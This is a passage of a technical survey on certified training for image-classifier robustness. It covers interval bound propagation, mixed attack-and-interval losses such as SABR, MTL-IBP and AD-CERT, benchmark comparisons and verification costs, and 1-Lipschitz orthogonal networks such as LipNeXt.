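|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound throughout | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

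IBP was the loosest bound, yet training with it produced the best network in both columns. Across all the datasets and networks tested, a tighter bound beat it only once, by 41.1% to 40.4%. The most informative comparison is with hBox, which treats affine layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies everything IBP does. The best possible network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best possible network for IBP. Since hBox did worse in practice, training with it must have failed to find good weights.

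Jovanović and colleagues proposed two reasons. One is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For any w from −1 to 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and IBP computes this bound exactly. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN uses only one of the triangle relaxation's two lower lines, either zero or the ReLU's input, whichever leaves the smaller area below the upper line. As w rises past 0, the choice switches from zero to the ReLU's input, and the lower bound drops from 1 to 0. Just above w = 0, the bound equals w, so following its gradient to increase the bound means raising w, although lowering w slightly would return the bound to 1. Large networks have many such jumps, and the gradients contain no information about them.

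The other reason is sensitivity, meaning that some bounds depend on the weights in a very complicated way. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, each output bound becomes a function of δ. For IBP, this function is piecewise linear. The linear bounds in CROWN and DeepZ include a division by u − l, the width of a ReLU's input range, which also depends on δ. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can multiply at each layer. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons each, the formula gives a worst-case degree of 60,000. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

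The table alone is weak evidence for these explanations, since the five bounds differ in several ways at once. A more controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues suggests that a few jumps can be worth accepting for a tighter bound, but that many jumps ruin training. They loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. Widening both ends by 2 gave 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. They then widened each end by a varying amount between 0 and 2 that jumped at regular spacings, which makes the bound tighter but discontinuous. Certified accuracy rose to 78.3% with few jumps, but fell to 68.0% with 100 times as many and to 24.9% with 300 times as many, although the average looseness was about the same across these three cases.

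They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, for instance by always using the same lower line in CROWN. Removing one problem often introduced another or made the bound looser, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

### How training tightens the intervals

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied how training with IBP changes the network. They measured the tightness of the intervals by dividing the width of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs by the width of the box from interval propagation. A ratio of 1 means the intervals are exact, and a ratio near 0 means they are nearly useless. In the earlier example where each layer turns a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the ratio is 1/2 after two layers and 1/32 after ten.

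For two layers without ReLUs, the true half-width is |W₂W₁|ε and the interval half-width is |W₂||W₁|ε. Interval propagation takes absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative terms can't cancel. With random weights and 500 neurons in the middle layer, the true half-width is about 0.056 times the interval half-width. This ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the width and shrinks exponentially with depth.

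The two half-widths agree only if, for every input and output, all the paths that connect them have the same sign. If the combined matrix W₂W₁ is 10 × 10 and no weights are zero, this condition allows only 19 of its 100 signs to be chosen freely. A network that nearly meets the condition is easy to certify but can represent fewer functions, which helps explain why IBP reduces standard accuracy so much.

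Mao and colleagues proved, under technical assumptions and for networks without ReLUs, that IBP training raises the ratio. They then measured the ratio on networks with ReLUs, using boxes so small that no ReLU switches within them. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training gave a ratio of 0.001 and a standard accuracy of 81.2%, while IBP training gave 0.803 and 63.0%. At 8/255, adversarial training gave 0.007 and 69.3%, while IBP training gave 0.977 and 42.2%.

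Such high ratios are not always necessary. COLT, a method that combines adversarial training with tighter bounds, had a ratio of 0.009 at 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 51.3% for IBP, because strong verifiers can certify a network even when plain intervals can't. At 8/255, where the perturbation set is larger and verification harder, IBP had the higher certified accuracy, at 31.0% compared with 26.7% for COLT. Forcing the intervals to be nearly exact therefore seems to help mainly at large radii.

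The same analysis helps explain why researchers settled on CNN-7. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. More depth adds capacity, but it also requires constraining the weights more strongly to keep the intervals narrow. Wider layers kept raising training accuracy, with diminishing returns. On test images, doubling the width of CNN-7 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

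### Smoothing the loss so that tighter bounds can win

If jumps and local optima are what hold back tighter bounds, removing them should reverse the ranking. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, did this by averaging the loss over many slightly different copies of the network. Instead of the loss L(θ) at the current weights θ, they minimised

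the average of L(θ + noise)

where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Averaging turns a jump into a slope, because as the weights approach the jump, a growing share of the noisy copies falls on the other side. Balauca and colleagues proved that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast, and that its local optima are less sharp.

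Computing the exact average requires too much computation, so PGPE and RGS estimate it. PGPE uses only the values of the loss at noisy copies of the weights, so it works even when a bound has no usable gradient. RGS averages gradients at the noisy copies and is up to 40 times faster. The effect of smoothing depends heavily on the amount of noise, σ. On a small convolutional network, σ = 0.000001 left the loss jagged, σ = 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, and σ = 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

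In one comparison using ordinary gradients, IBP had the highest certified accuracy at 91.23%, followed by DeepPoly (mathematically the same bound as CROWN) at 90.04%. With RGS, DeepPoly reached 91.88% and IBP fell to 90.46%. This supports the view that optimisation caused the paradox. However, the best smoothed result was only 0.65 points above ordinary IBP, and smoothing requires computing DeepPoly, which takes more computation than IBP, on several noisy copies of the network at each step.

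### What interval-certified networks can represent

In one sense, interval bounds don't limit what a perfectly trained network can do. Baader and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Jovanović and colleagues take this as a sign that the certified accuracies reached in practice are far below the theoretical limit.

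According to Mao and colleagues, Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that interval bounds cannot be precise for functions with points of non-invertibility, such as places where a function turns back on itself. The absolute value of x, which turns at zero, is a simple example. A network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, the true range is 0 to 1, but each ReLU separately ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval for the sum is 0 to 2. Adding a layer that caps the output at 1 corrects this case, but for x between −0.5 and 0.5, the interval is still 0 to 1, while the true range is 0 to 0.5.

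The two theorems are compatible because intervals can get ever closer to the true range without being exact everywhere. Neither guarantees that training will find a good network. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) addresses that question. According to Mao and colleagues, it shows that IBP training converges to a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. That optimum is for the loss on the training images, so reaching it does not guarantee high certified accuracy on new ones.

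### A separate radius for each image

Ordinary IBP training uses the same radius for every image, including those the network can barely classify. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, argued that this lowers standard accuracy unnecessarily. Their method, ACERT, trains each image at the largest radius that interval bounds can currently certify for it, up to a fixed cap. A misclassified image gets a radius of zero, so its interval loss equals the ordinary loss.

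The certified radius is the ε at which the lower bound on the margin reaches zero. The bound normally falls steadily as ε grows, so a standard root-finding algorithm usually finds the radius in two to four iterations. The training step then raises the lower bound at that radius, which makes the radius grow. The method still did worse unless the cap rose slowly from zero.

Nurlanov and colleagues varied κ to compare methods at equal standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at 75% standard accuracy, ACERT's average certified radius was 18% of the cap, compared with 9% for the method of Shi and colleagues. On TinyImageNet, at 38% standard accuracy, the figures were 14% and 7%. All these radii come from interval bounds alone. A stronger verifier could narrow the gap or change the ranking, especially at high standard accuracy, where intervals tend to be loose.

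## Combining attacks with interval bounds

ACERT makes interval training less strict by giving difficult images a smaller radius. Most recent methods keep the full radius and replace part of the interval bound with an attack. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and intervals give an upper bound, so a loss between the two can be closer to the true value than either. Networks trained this way are more accurate than interval-trained ones. Verifiers can also certify more of their predictions at small radii, but this takes much more computation.

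### Why interval training over-regularises

Regularisation is any pressure on a network's weights beyond fitting the training labels. The interval loss regularises heavily because it penalises all interval width, including width that exists only because the bound is loose.

For example, the earlier classifier that scores its two classes as 3a and a + b is robust at a = 1, b = 0.5 and ε = 0.4. Its margin is at least 0.3, but bounding each score separately gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 5ε = −0.5. The worst-case loss is 0.55, while the interval loss is 0.97, so training on the interval loss would keep narrowing the intervals of a classifier that is already robust. In a real network, this narrowing reduces accuracy because networks with narrow intervals can represent fewer functions. The narrowing is also unnecessary here, since the linear bounds in α,β-CROWN would certify this classifier immediately.

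Kaulen and colleagues collected published results that show the same pattern. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a network trained with IBP had a standard accuracy of 66.84%, and quick verification certified 52.85% of the test images. A network trained with MTL-IBP, one of the mixed losses described below, had a standard accuracy of 80.11%. CROWN certified only 51.35% of the images for this network, but a complete verifier using branch and bound certified 63.24%. The mixed loss slightly reduced the accuracy that quick verifiers could certify, but it raised standard accuracy and the accuracy that the complete verifier could certify by much more. At 8/255, the complete verifier added much less, raising certified accuracy for MTL-IBP from 34.64% to 35.44%.

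### SABR: a small box around an adversarial image

SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues published in 2023, computes interval bounds over only a small box inside the perturbation set and uses an attack to choose where to place the box. Its main setting, τ, is the radius of the box as a fraction of ε.

In one training step, PGD first finds an adversarial image within ε of the original. The program then moves each colour value of that image back to within (1 − τ)ε of its original value, if it is farther away than that. The result becomes the centre of the small box:

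centre = adversarial image, clipped to within (1 − τ)ε of the original

SABR loss = interval loss over all images within τε of the centre

The box stays inside the full ball because (1 − τ)ε + τε = ε. It still contains the adversarial image because the clipping moves no colour value by more than τε. The program passes the box through the network as intervals, computes cross-entropy from the lower bounds on the leads, and updates the weights.

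In the example above, the attack lowers a to 0.6 and raises b to 0.9. With τ = 1/2, the clipped centre is a = 0.8, b = 0.7, where the margin is 0.9. The box has a radius of 0.2, so the interval bound is 0.9 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.1. The loss is 0.74, between the worst-case loss of 0.55 and the full interval loss of 0.97.

The excess width of the intervals grows from layer to layer, so starting with a smaller box leads to much less excess at the end. The best size depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used τ = 0.7 at 8/255 but 0.01 at 2/255, where the box is barely larger than the adversarial image. SABR can also reduce the intervals' influence by multiplying the bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU.

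### MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and TAPS

MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes both estimates in full and averages the losses:

training loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

This is the formula of Gowal and colleagues with the attack loss in place of the ordinary loss. In each training step, PGD finds an adversarial copy of every image in the batch, and the network's loss on these copies is the attack loss. The program then passes the full ball around each original image through the network as intervals to get the interval loss, and backpropagates through the weighted sum of the two losses. In the example, α = 1/2 gives a loss of 0.76.

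The best α can be tiny. De Palma used 0.5 at 8/255, but 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.002 on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Such a small weight still matters because the interval loss is unbounded. If the lower bound on a lead is −250, the interval loss is about 250, and a weight of 0.004 adds about 1 to the training loss. At small radii, the interval term probably serves mainly to stop the intervals from becoming enormous.

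SABR and MTL-IBP take about the same time to train. Melis and colleagues estimate that, with an M-step attack, each takes the equivalent of M + 2 ordinary training passes per batch, compared with two for IBP alone.

CC-IBP, from the same 2024 work as MTL-IBP, averages the leads instead of the losses. For each wrong class, it adds (1 − α) times the correct class's lead on the adversarial image to α times the interval lower bound on that lead, then computes cross-entropy from the results. With α = 1/2, the lead in the example is (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.1 and the loss is 0.74. SABR gave the same value, but only because the example has no ReLUs. For convex losses such as cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss at the same α.

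TAPS (2023) splits the network in two, passes intervals through the first part, and runs PGD inside the resulting box to estimate the worst-case loss after the second part. The attack underestimates this loss, which offsets some of the overestimate from the intervals. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box. Both are slow on datasets with many classes because they run a separate attack for each class.

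### Expressive losses and the source of the proof

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues also defined a loss with a setting α as expressive if it equals the attack loss at α = 0, equals the interval loss at α = 1, and rises continuously from one to the other. MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR all have this property, with τ serving as α in SABR. According to De Palma, the 2024 work found expressivity crucial for good results because it lets a researcher choose any balance between adversarial and interval training.

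Melis and colleagues tested the effect of this balance on TinyImageNet by training networks with a related loss of their own, using eight values of α between 0.05 and 0.0005. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. The initial rise is further evidence of over-regularisation, since putting less weight on the intervals made the networks more accurate and more often certifiable. Below the best α for certified accuracy, the networks presumably became too similar to adversarially trained ones for the verifier to handle.

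For α below 1, these losses are not sound bounds, so a low loss does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. SABR computes bounds only for images in the small box, which on CIFAR-10 with τ = 0.7 takes up about 10^−476 of the volume of the full ball. The attack loss can also exceed the worst-case loss in the ball, because the attack sometimes searches outside it. For networks tested at 2/255, De Palma ran the attack at 2.1 times that radius.

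The training loss doesn't affect the validity of the certificates, which come from a verifier that checks the finished network over the full ball. Melis and colleagues first excluded the test images that the network misclassified or on which AutoAttack succeeded. They then tried IBP, CROWN, CROWN with optimised bounds, and finally branch and bound for up to 400 seconds, running each verifier only on the images that the previous one had failed to certify.

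The value of an unsound loss is a poor guide to which version of a network will get the most certificates, and checking every version with a complete verifier would take too long. Melis and colleagues therefore averaged the weights from different points in training instead of picking the version with the lowest loss.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate and harder to fool than certified ones, but verifiers can prove little about them. Knowledge distillation can pass on some of this accuracy and robustness by training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student, and its weights stay fixed. The student learns to respond to an adversarial copy of an image as the teacher responds to the original.

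CC-Dist, by De Palma, matches features, which are the values that enter the network's last layer. It adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature, the program computes a mixed interval:

lower end = (1 − α) × student's feature on the adversarial image + α × interval lower bound

upper end = (1 − α) × student's feature on the adversarial image + α × interval upper bound

It then takes the squared distance from the teacher's feature to the farther end, averages this over all features, and multiplies the average by 5. Suppose the teacher's feature is 2, the student's is 1.8, and the student's interval runs from 0 to 5. With α = 0.01, the interval shrinks to about 1.78 to 1.83, and the squared distance is about 0.05. With α = 0.5, it shrinks to 0.9 to 3.4, and the squared distance is 1.96. At small α, the term mostly trains the student to match the teacher's features, while at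 large α it also trains the student to have narrower intervals.

De Palma trained six networks each with CC-Dist and plain CC-IBP. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, distillation raised mean standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On ImageNet64, it raised standard accuracy from 26.41% to 28.62% and certified accuracy from 13.56% to 14.12%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised standard accuracy by about one point, but the certified accuracies of 34.89% and 35.05% were too close to tell which method was better.

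AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, matches the probabilities that the networks assign to the classes. Its loss is

(1 − α) × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + α × interval loss

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for class i on the original image and qᵢ is the student's on the adversarial image. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A training step is the same as in MTL-IBP, except that the teacher also classifies the original image and its probabilities replace the label in the attack part of the loss.

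Melis and colleagues prove that this part has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. The gradient for each score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, qᵢ − pᵢ, so it vanishes once the two match. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the loss is lowest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. With plain labels, the loss would keep falling as this gap grew. Because the target depends on the teacher, this part is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the strict definition of an expressive loss.

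The improvement may not come mainly from the teacher's robustness. In single runs at 8/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 35.85% with an adversarially trained teacher and 35.37% with an ordinary one, while CC-IBP without a teacher reached 34.80%. Part of the gain may therefore come from using probabilities as targets instead of plain labels. For CC-Dist, however, De Palma found that ordinary teachers gave worse results and considers a robust teacher essential.

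### Results on the standard benchmarks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use different code and tune their methods to different degrees. Mao, Balauca and Vechev published CTBench in 2025 to reduce this problem. They put the main methods in one software library and tuned each by grid search, with up to 250 settings per benchmark. Better tuning helped IBP, the oldest method, the most. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 55.99%, while MTL-IBP's rose from 63.24% to 64.41%.

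In the table below, the figures for IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP come from CTBench, which Melis and colleagues also used to build AD-CERT. The figures for CC-IBP and CC-Dist come from De Palma's first run of each. The TAPS row shows whichever of TAPS and STAPS had the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: standard | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: standard | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: standard | Certified |
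|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 30.58% | 20.96% |
| TAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 30.63% | 22.31% |
| CC-IBP | 79.51% | 63.50% | 54.46% | 35.42% | 41.28% | 26.53% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
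| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Adding attacks brought large gains at the two smaller radii. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was about nine points higher than IBP's at 2/255 and eight points higher on TinyImageNet, and standard accuracy rose by even more. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by only 0.56 points, although standard accuracy rose by five. On MNIST, where there is little room for improvement, AD-CERT reached 93.98% certified accuracy at radius 0.3, compared with 93.80% for IBP.

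A better verifier would hardly help at 8/255. The AD-CERT network resisted AutoAttack on 36.69% of the test images, so even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by less than one point. Its teacher resisted AutoAttack on 41.99% and had a standard accuracy of 73.55%, 20 points above the student's, so making the student easier to verify lowered both its accuracy and its actual robustness. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius, since SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of one, reached a certified accuracy of 40.39%.

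Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist, which matches features, and AD-CERT, which matches probabilities, with the same library, teachers and verifier, because the table doesn't show which approach is better. AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy on all three benchmarks, with 65.20% against 59.80% at 2/255, 35.60% against 34.55% at 8/255, and 27.68% against 23.57% on TinyImageNet. CC-Dist had the higher standard accuracy on all three, by 1.7 points on average. When Melis and colleagues matched the teacher's probabilities on the original images as well as the adversarial ones, AD-CERT's certified accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average.

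This comparison probably understates CC-Dist's performance, because both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. In De Palma's experiments, CC-Dist reached 64.60% at 2/255, nearly five points higher than here. Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning could narrow the gap, but note that the weight on the intervals and the ℓ1 penalty matched De Palma's, which leaves the teacher as the main difference. When they varied the teacher at 8/255, AD-CERT stayed ahead.

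The accuracies under attack suggest another explanation. At 2/255, the CC-Dist network classified 69.97% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, and the AD-CERT network 68.38%. The CC-Dist network therefore seems harder to verify rather than less robust. It may have been closer to the adversarial end of the trade-off, in which case a larger α might have restored some of its certified accuracy. A comparison at a single setting can't rule this out.

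### Comparing methods under equal tuning

Kaulen and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves instead. For each method and benchmark, they tried 300 settings in three runs of 100. They chose the settings by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. They were looking for the Pareto front, the settings where neither standard nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They also varied details that earlier papers had usually fixed, such as the optimiser, schedule length and training radius.

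Running a complete verifier on every trial would have taken too long, so the search used quick verifiers. α,β-CROWN then checked some of the best networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The main comparison covered IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, but not TAPS or the two distillation methods.

The older methods had been under-tuned. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP originally reached 71.52% standard accuracy and 53.97% certified accuracy, and a setting found in the search raised these to 76.78% and 59.86%. Both IBP and CROWN-IBP did better with more weight on the ordinary loss early in training, although later work had dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to interval loss as unnecessary. CROWN-IBP also did better at 2/255 when it kept more weight on its tighter bound until the end of training. At 8/255, that weight had to fall almost to zero, so the advantage of ending with looser bounds may be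 greatest at large radii.

Newer methods also improved. On TinyImageNet, the standard accuracy of MTL-IBP rose from 35.97% in CTBench to 39.75%, and its certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%. One setting for SABR reached 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy, compared with 30.58% and 20.96% in CTBench. MTL-IBP's new certified accuracy is about 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, at nearly the same standard accuracy. Tuning an older method more thoroughly therefore helped more on this dataset than distillation did, though AD-CERT might also improve with more tuning, since Melis and colleagues did little. At both small radii, SABR tended to do best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

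At 8/255, all four methods had points on the combined front. IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy with 50.98% standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 35.27% with 54.18%. IBP and CROWN-IBP had the better trade-offs toward the high end of standard accuracy. IBP's published certified accuracy at this radius was 34.97% in 2021, less than one percentage point below AD-CERT's in 2026.

Random variation makes the small gaps between methods even less informative. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their best settings with three random seeds and found standard deviations as high as 0.5 points, so they treated only larger differences as meaningful. In the table, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by less than 0.5 points on all three benchmarks.

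Published scores are also too high because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images. To match earlier work, Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing settings on a fifth of the training images, which they had set aside. At 2/255, every curve was worse at every point than its counterpart tuned on test images, and at 8/255 nearly all of them were. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, if the networks didn't also learn from the ones set aside.

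The search is itself limited by its reliance on quick verifiers. For the MTL-IBP networks at 8/255, quick and complete verification ranked the settings almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. At 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed settings that would have done better under complete verification. Each correlation was computed from only about ten networks.

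### The cost of verification after training

Complete verification can take far longer than training. On part of an A100 graphics processor, Melis and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train AD-CERT for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and 73 hours to certify it. At 8/255, training took about 4 hours and certification 10. Certification takes longer at the smaller radius because many images are robust but quick verifiers can't prove it, which leaves more of them for branch and bound.

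Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,315 hours verifying ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, or about five and a half days per network, compared with 237 hours for the entire search for the settings. Verifying the SABR networks took 1,590 hours, but verifying those trained with plain IBP took only 226. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the totals to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR. The shorter limit lowered the certified accuracies somewhat but left nearly the same settings on the front. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend short limits for comparing settings, and argue that future training methods should aim for networks that are quick to verify.

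Kaulen also proposed the certified-training problems in the 2026 verification competition to measure progress on this bottleneck. Ladner and colleagues put the certified accuracy of the set's ordinary CNN-7 for 2/255 at 66.04%. Its standard accuracy is 83.54%, so it beats every method in the table above on both measures. At 8/255, the set's CNN-7 reached 57.19% standard accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy, again improving on the table but only in standard accuracy. Verification attempts that timed out took about 830 hours across the whole set.

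## Image networks with a Lipschitz constant of one

A network with a known Lipschitz constant gets its certified radius from a single forward pass, without the hours of verification that mixed losses require. It is hard, however, to build an accurate network whose constant is both known and small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with up to two billion parameters by making every layer's constant exactly one. Its certificates are for ℓ2 distances. SortNet, the best-known counterpart for ℓ∞, needs a very different kind of neuron.

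### Why multiplying layer constants usually fails

If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, and the next does the same, the two together stretch them by at most a factor of 9. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the individual functions' constants. Under the ℓ2 distance, an affine layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. The product for a whole network is therefore easy to compute, but it is usually far larger than the network's actual constant.

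For example, suppose one layer turns a and b into 3a and b/2, and the next halves its first input and triples its second. Biases keep every ReLU's input positive. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the product of the constants is 9. But the outputs are 1.5a and 1.5b plus fixed offsets, so the true constant of the two layers together is 1.5. With ten such pairs of layers, the product is about 3.5 billion and the true constant is about 58. A radius computed from the product would be about 60 million times too small.

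The product of the Lipschitz constants is so loose because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches most. This can't happen if every weight matrix is orthogonal (WᵀW is the identity matrix), because orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The earlier layer that turns a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 is orthogonal. Ten of these layers widen interval bounds by a factor of 32, but the product of their Lipschitz constants is 1, which is exact. In a real network the activations can still shrink some distances, so the product is only nearly tight.

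### The radius for many classes

If the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 distance, then

certified radius = margin / (√2 × L)

The √2 appears because the margin is a difference between two scores. If the input moves by a distance d, the score vector moves by at most Ld. In the worst case, the correct score falls by Ld/√2 and a rival score rises by the same amount, which cuts the margin by √2 × Ld. Hu and colleagues instead treat the correct class's lead over each other class as a separate function with its own Lipschitz constant K, and take the smallest value of lead/K. This needs no √2 because K already applies to the difference between the scores.

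Researchers usually test these networks at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. With L = 1, certifying these radii requires margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The radii are fairly small, since at 36/255, if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, each can change by only 0.65/255.

A large margin guarantees a large certified radius only if the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network around one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, and a margin of 0.34 is enough to certify that radius when the constant is one.

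### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

An ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality. One remedy is to add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity, but this leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Most methods instead train an unconstrained matrix and convert it to an orthogonal one before each use. BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced, computes its weights from a free matrix V:

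W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying by W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), the layer maps (a, b) to (−b, −a). W is orthogonal whatever values training gives V, as long as the columns of V are linearly independent.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because an orthogonal filter matrix doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. BRONet therefore applies a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and makes each of those matrices orthogonal. This requires complex numbers and extra computation in every pass.

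LipNeXt has no free matrix to convert. Its weights start orthogonal, and every update is itself a rotation. The optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. From the rest it builds a small matrix A that is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. The new weights are

W × (I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …)

The series in brackets is the exponential of A, which is orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric. Computing it fully at every step would take too long, but large networks train with small steps, so the sum of the first few terms is nearly exact. Hu and colleagues stop at A² when the size of A is below 0.05, add one or two terms for sizes up to 1, and compute the full exponential only above that.

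The errors are tiny but accumulate. In two dimensions, stopping the series at A² for a rotation by 0.03 radians lengthens vectors by one part in ten million, which would grow to about 1% after 100,000 such steps. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass over the data. To stabilise training, they also regularly return to earlier weights and apply only half of the update accumulated since then. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 73.2% with both measures, 72.3% without the replacement and 72.4% without the half-updates.

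LipNeXt can train in 16-bit arithmetic because all its operations are simple matrix products and shifts. On eight H100 processors, a pass over ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a network with a billion parameters, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The risk applies to Lipschitz certificates in general, and they cite a demonstration in which flaws in the code of an earlier method, GloRo, let it certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58 although attacks succeeded within that distance.

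### Shifts instead of convolutions

According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found a way to update convolution filters directly while keeping the convolution orthogonal. Attention, the usual alternative in large networks, has no finite Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt therefore combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels (the separate values stored at each pixel) by one pixel.

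Hu and colleagues support this choice with a theorem about convolutions that process each channel separately and wrap around at the image's edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem is too general as stated, because on an image three pixels wide, a filter with weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 in one row also preserves distances. But it holds for filters less than about half as wide as the image, which covers most practical cases.

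Each LipNeXt block adds a learned number for each position, multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the resulting channels, and multiplies by the transpose of R. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix, a bias and the activation. R lets successive blocks shift different mixtures of channels. The best version shifts a quarter of the channels, split equally between up, down, left and right. On CIFAR-10 its standard accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 62.2% without shifts and 79.0% with every channel shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel removes information about where features were.

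### Why ReLU is a poor fit

ReLU satisfies the Lipschitz constraint, but it discards all differences between negative inputs. Unlike an ordinary network, an orthogonal network can't compensate with larger weights in the next layer.

For example, the absolute value of x has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. But in the earlier construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each of the two affine layers has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and dividing both by √2 gives half the absolute value. Margins built this way would also be half as large. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that no stack of norm-constrained affine layers and ReLUs can represent the absolute value exactly. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove this limitation for networks with a single output.

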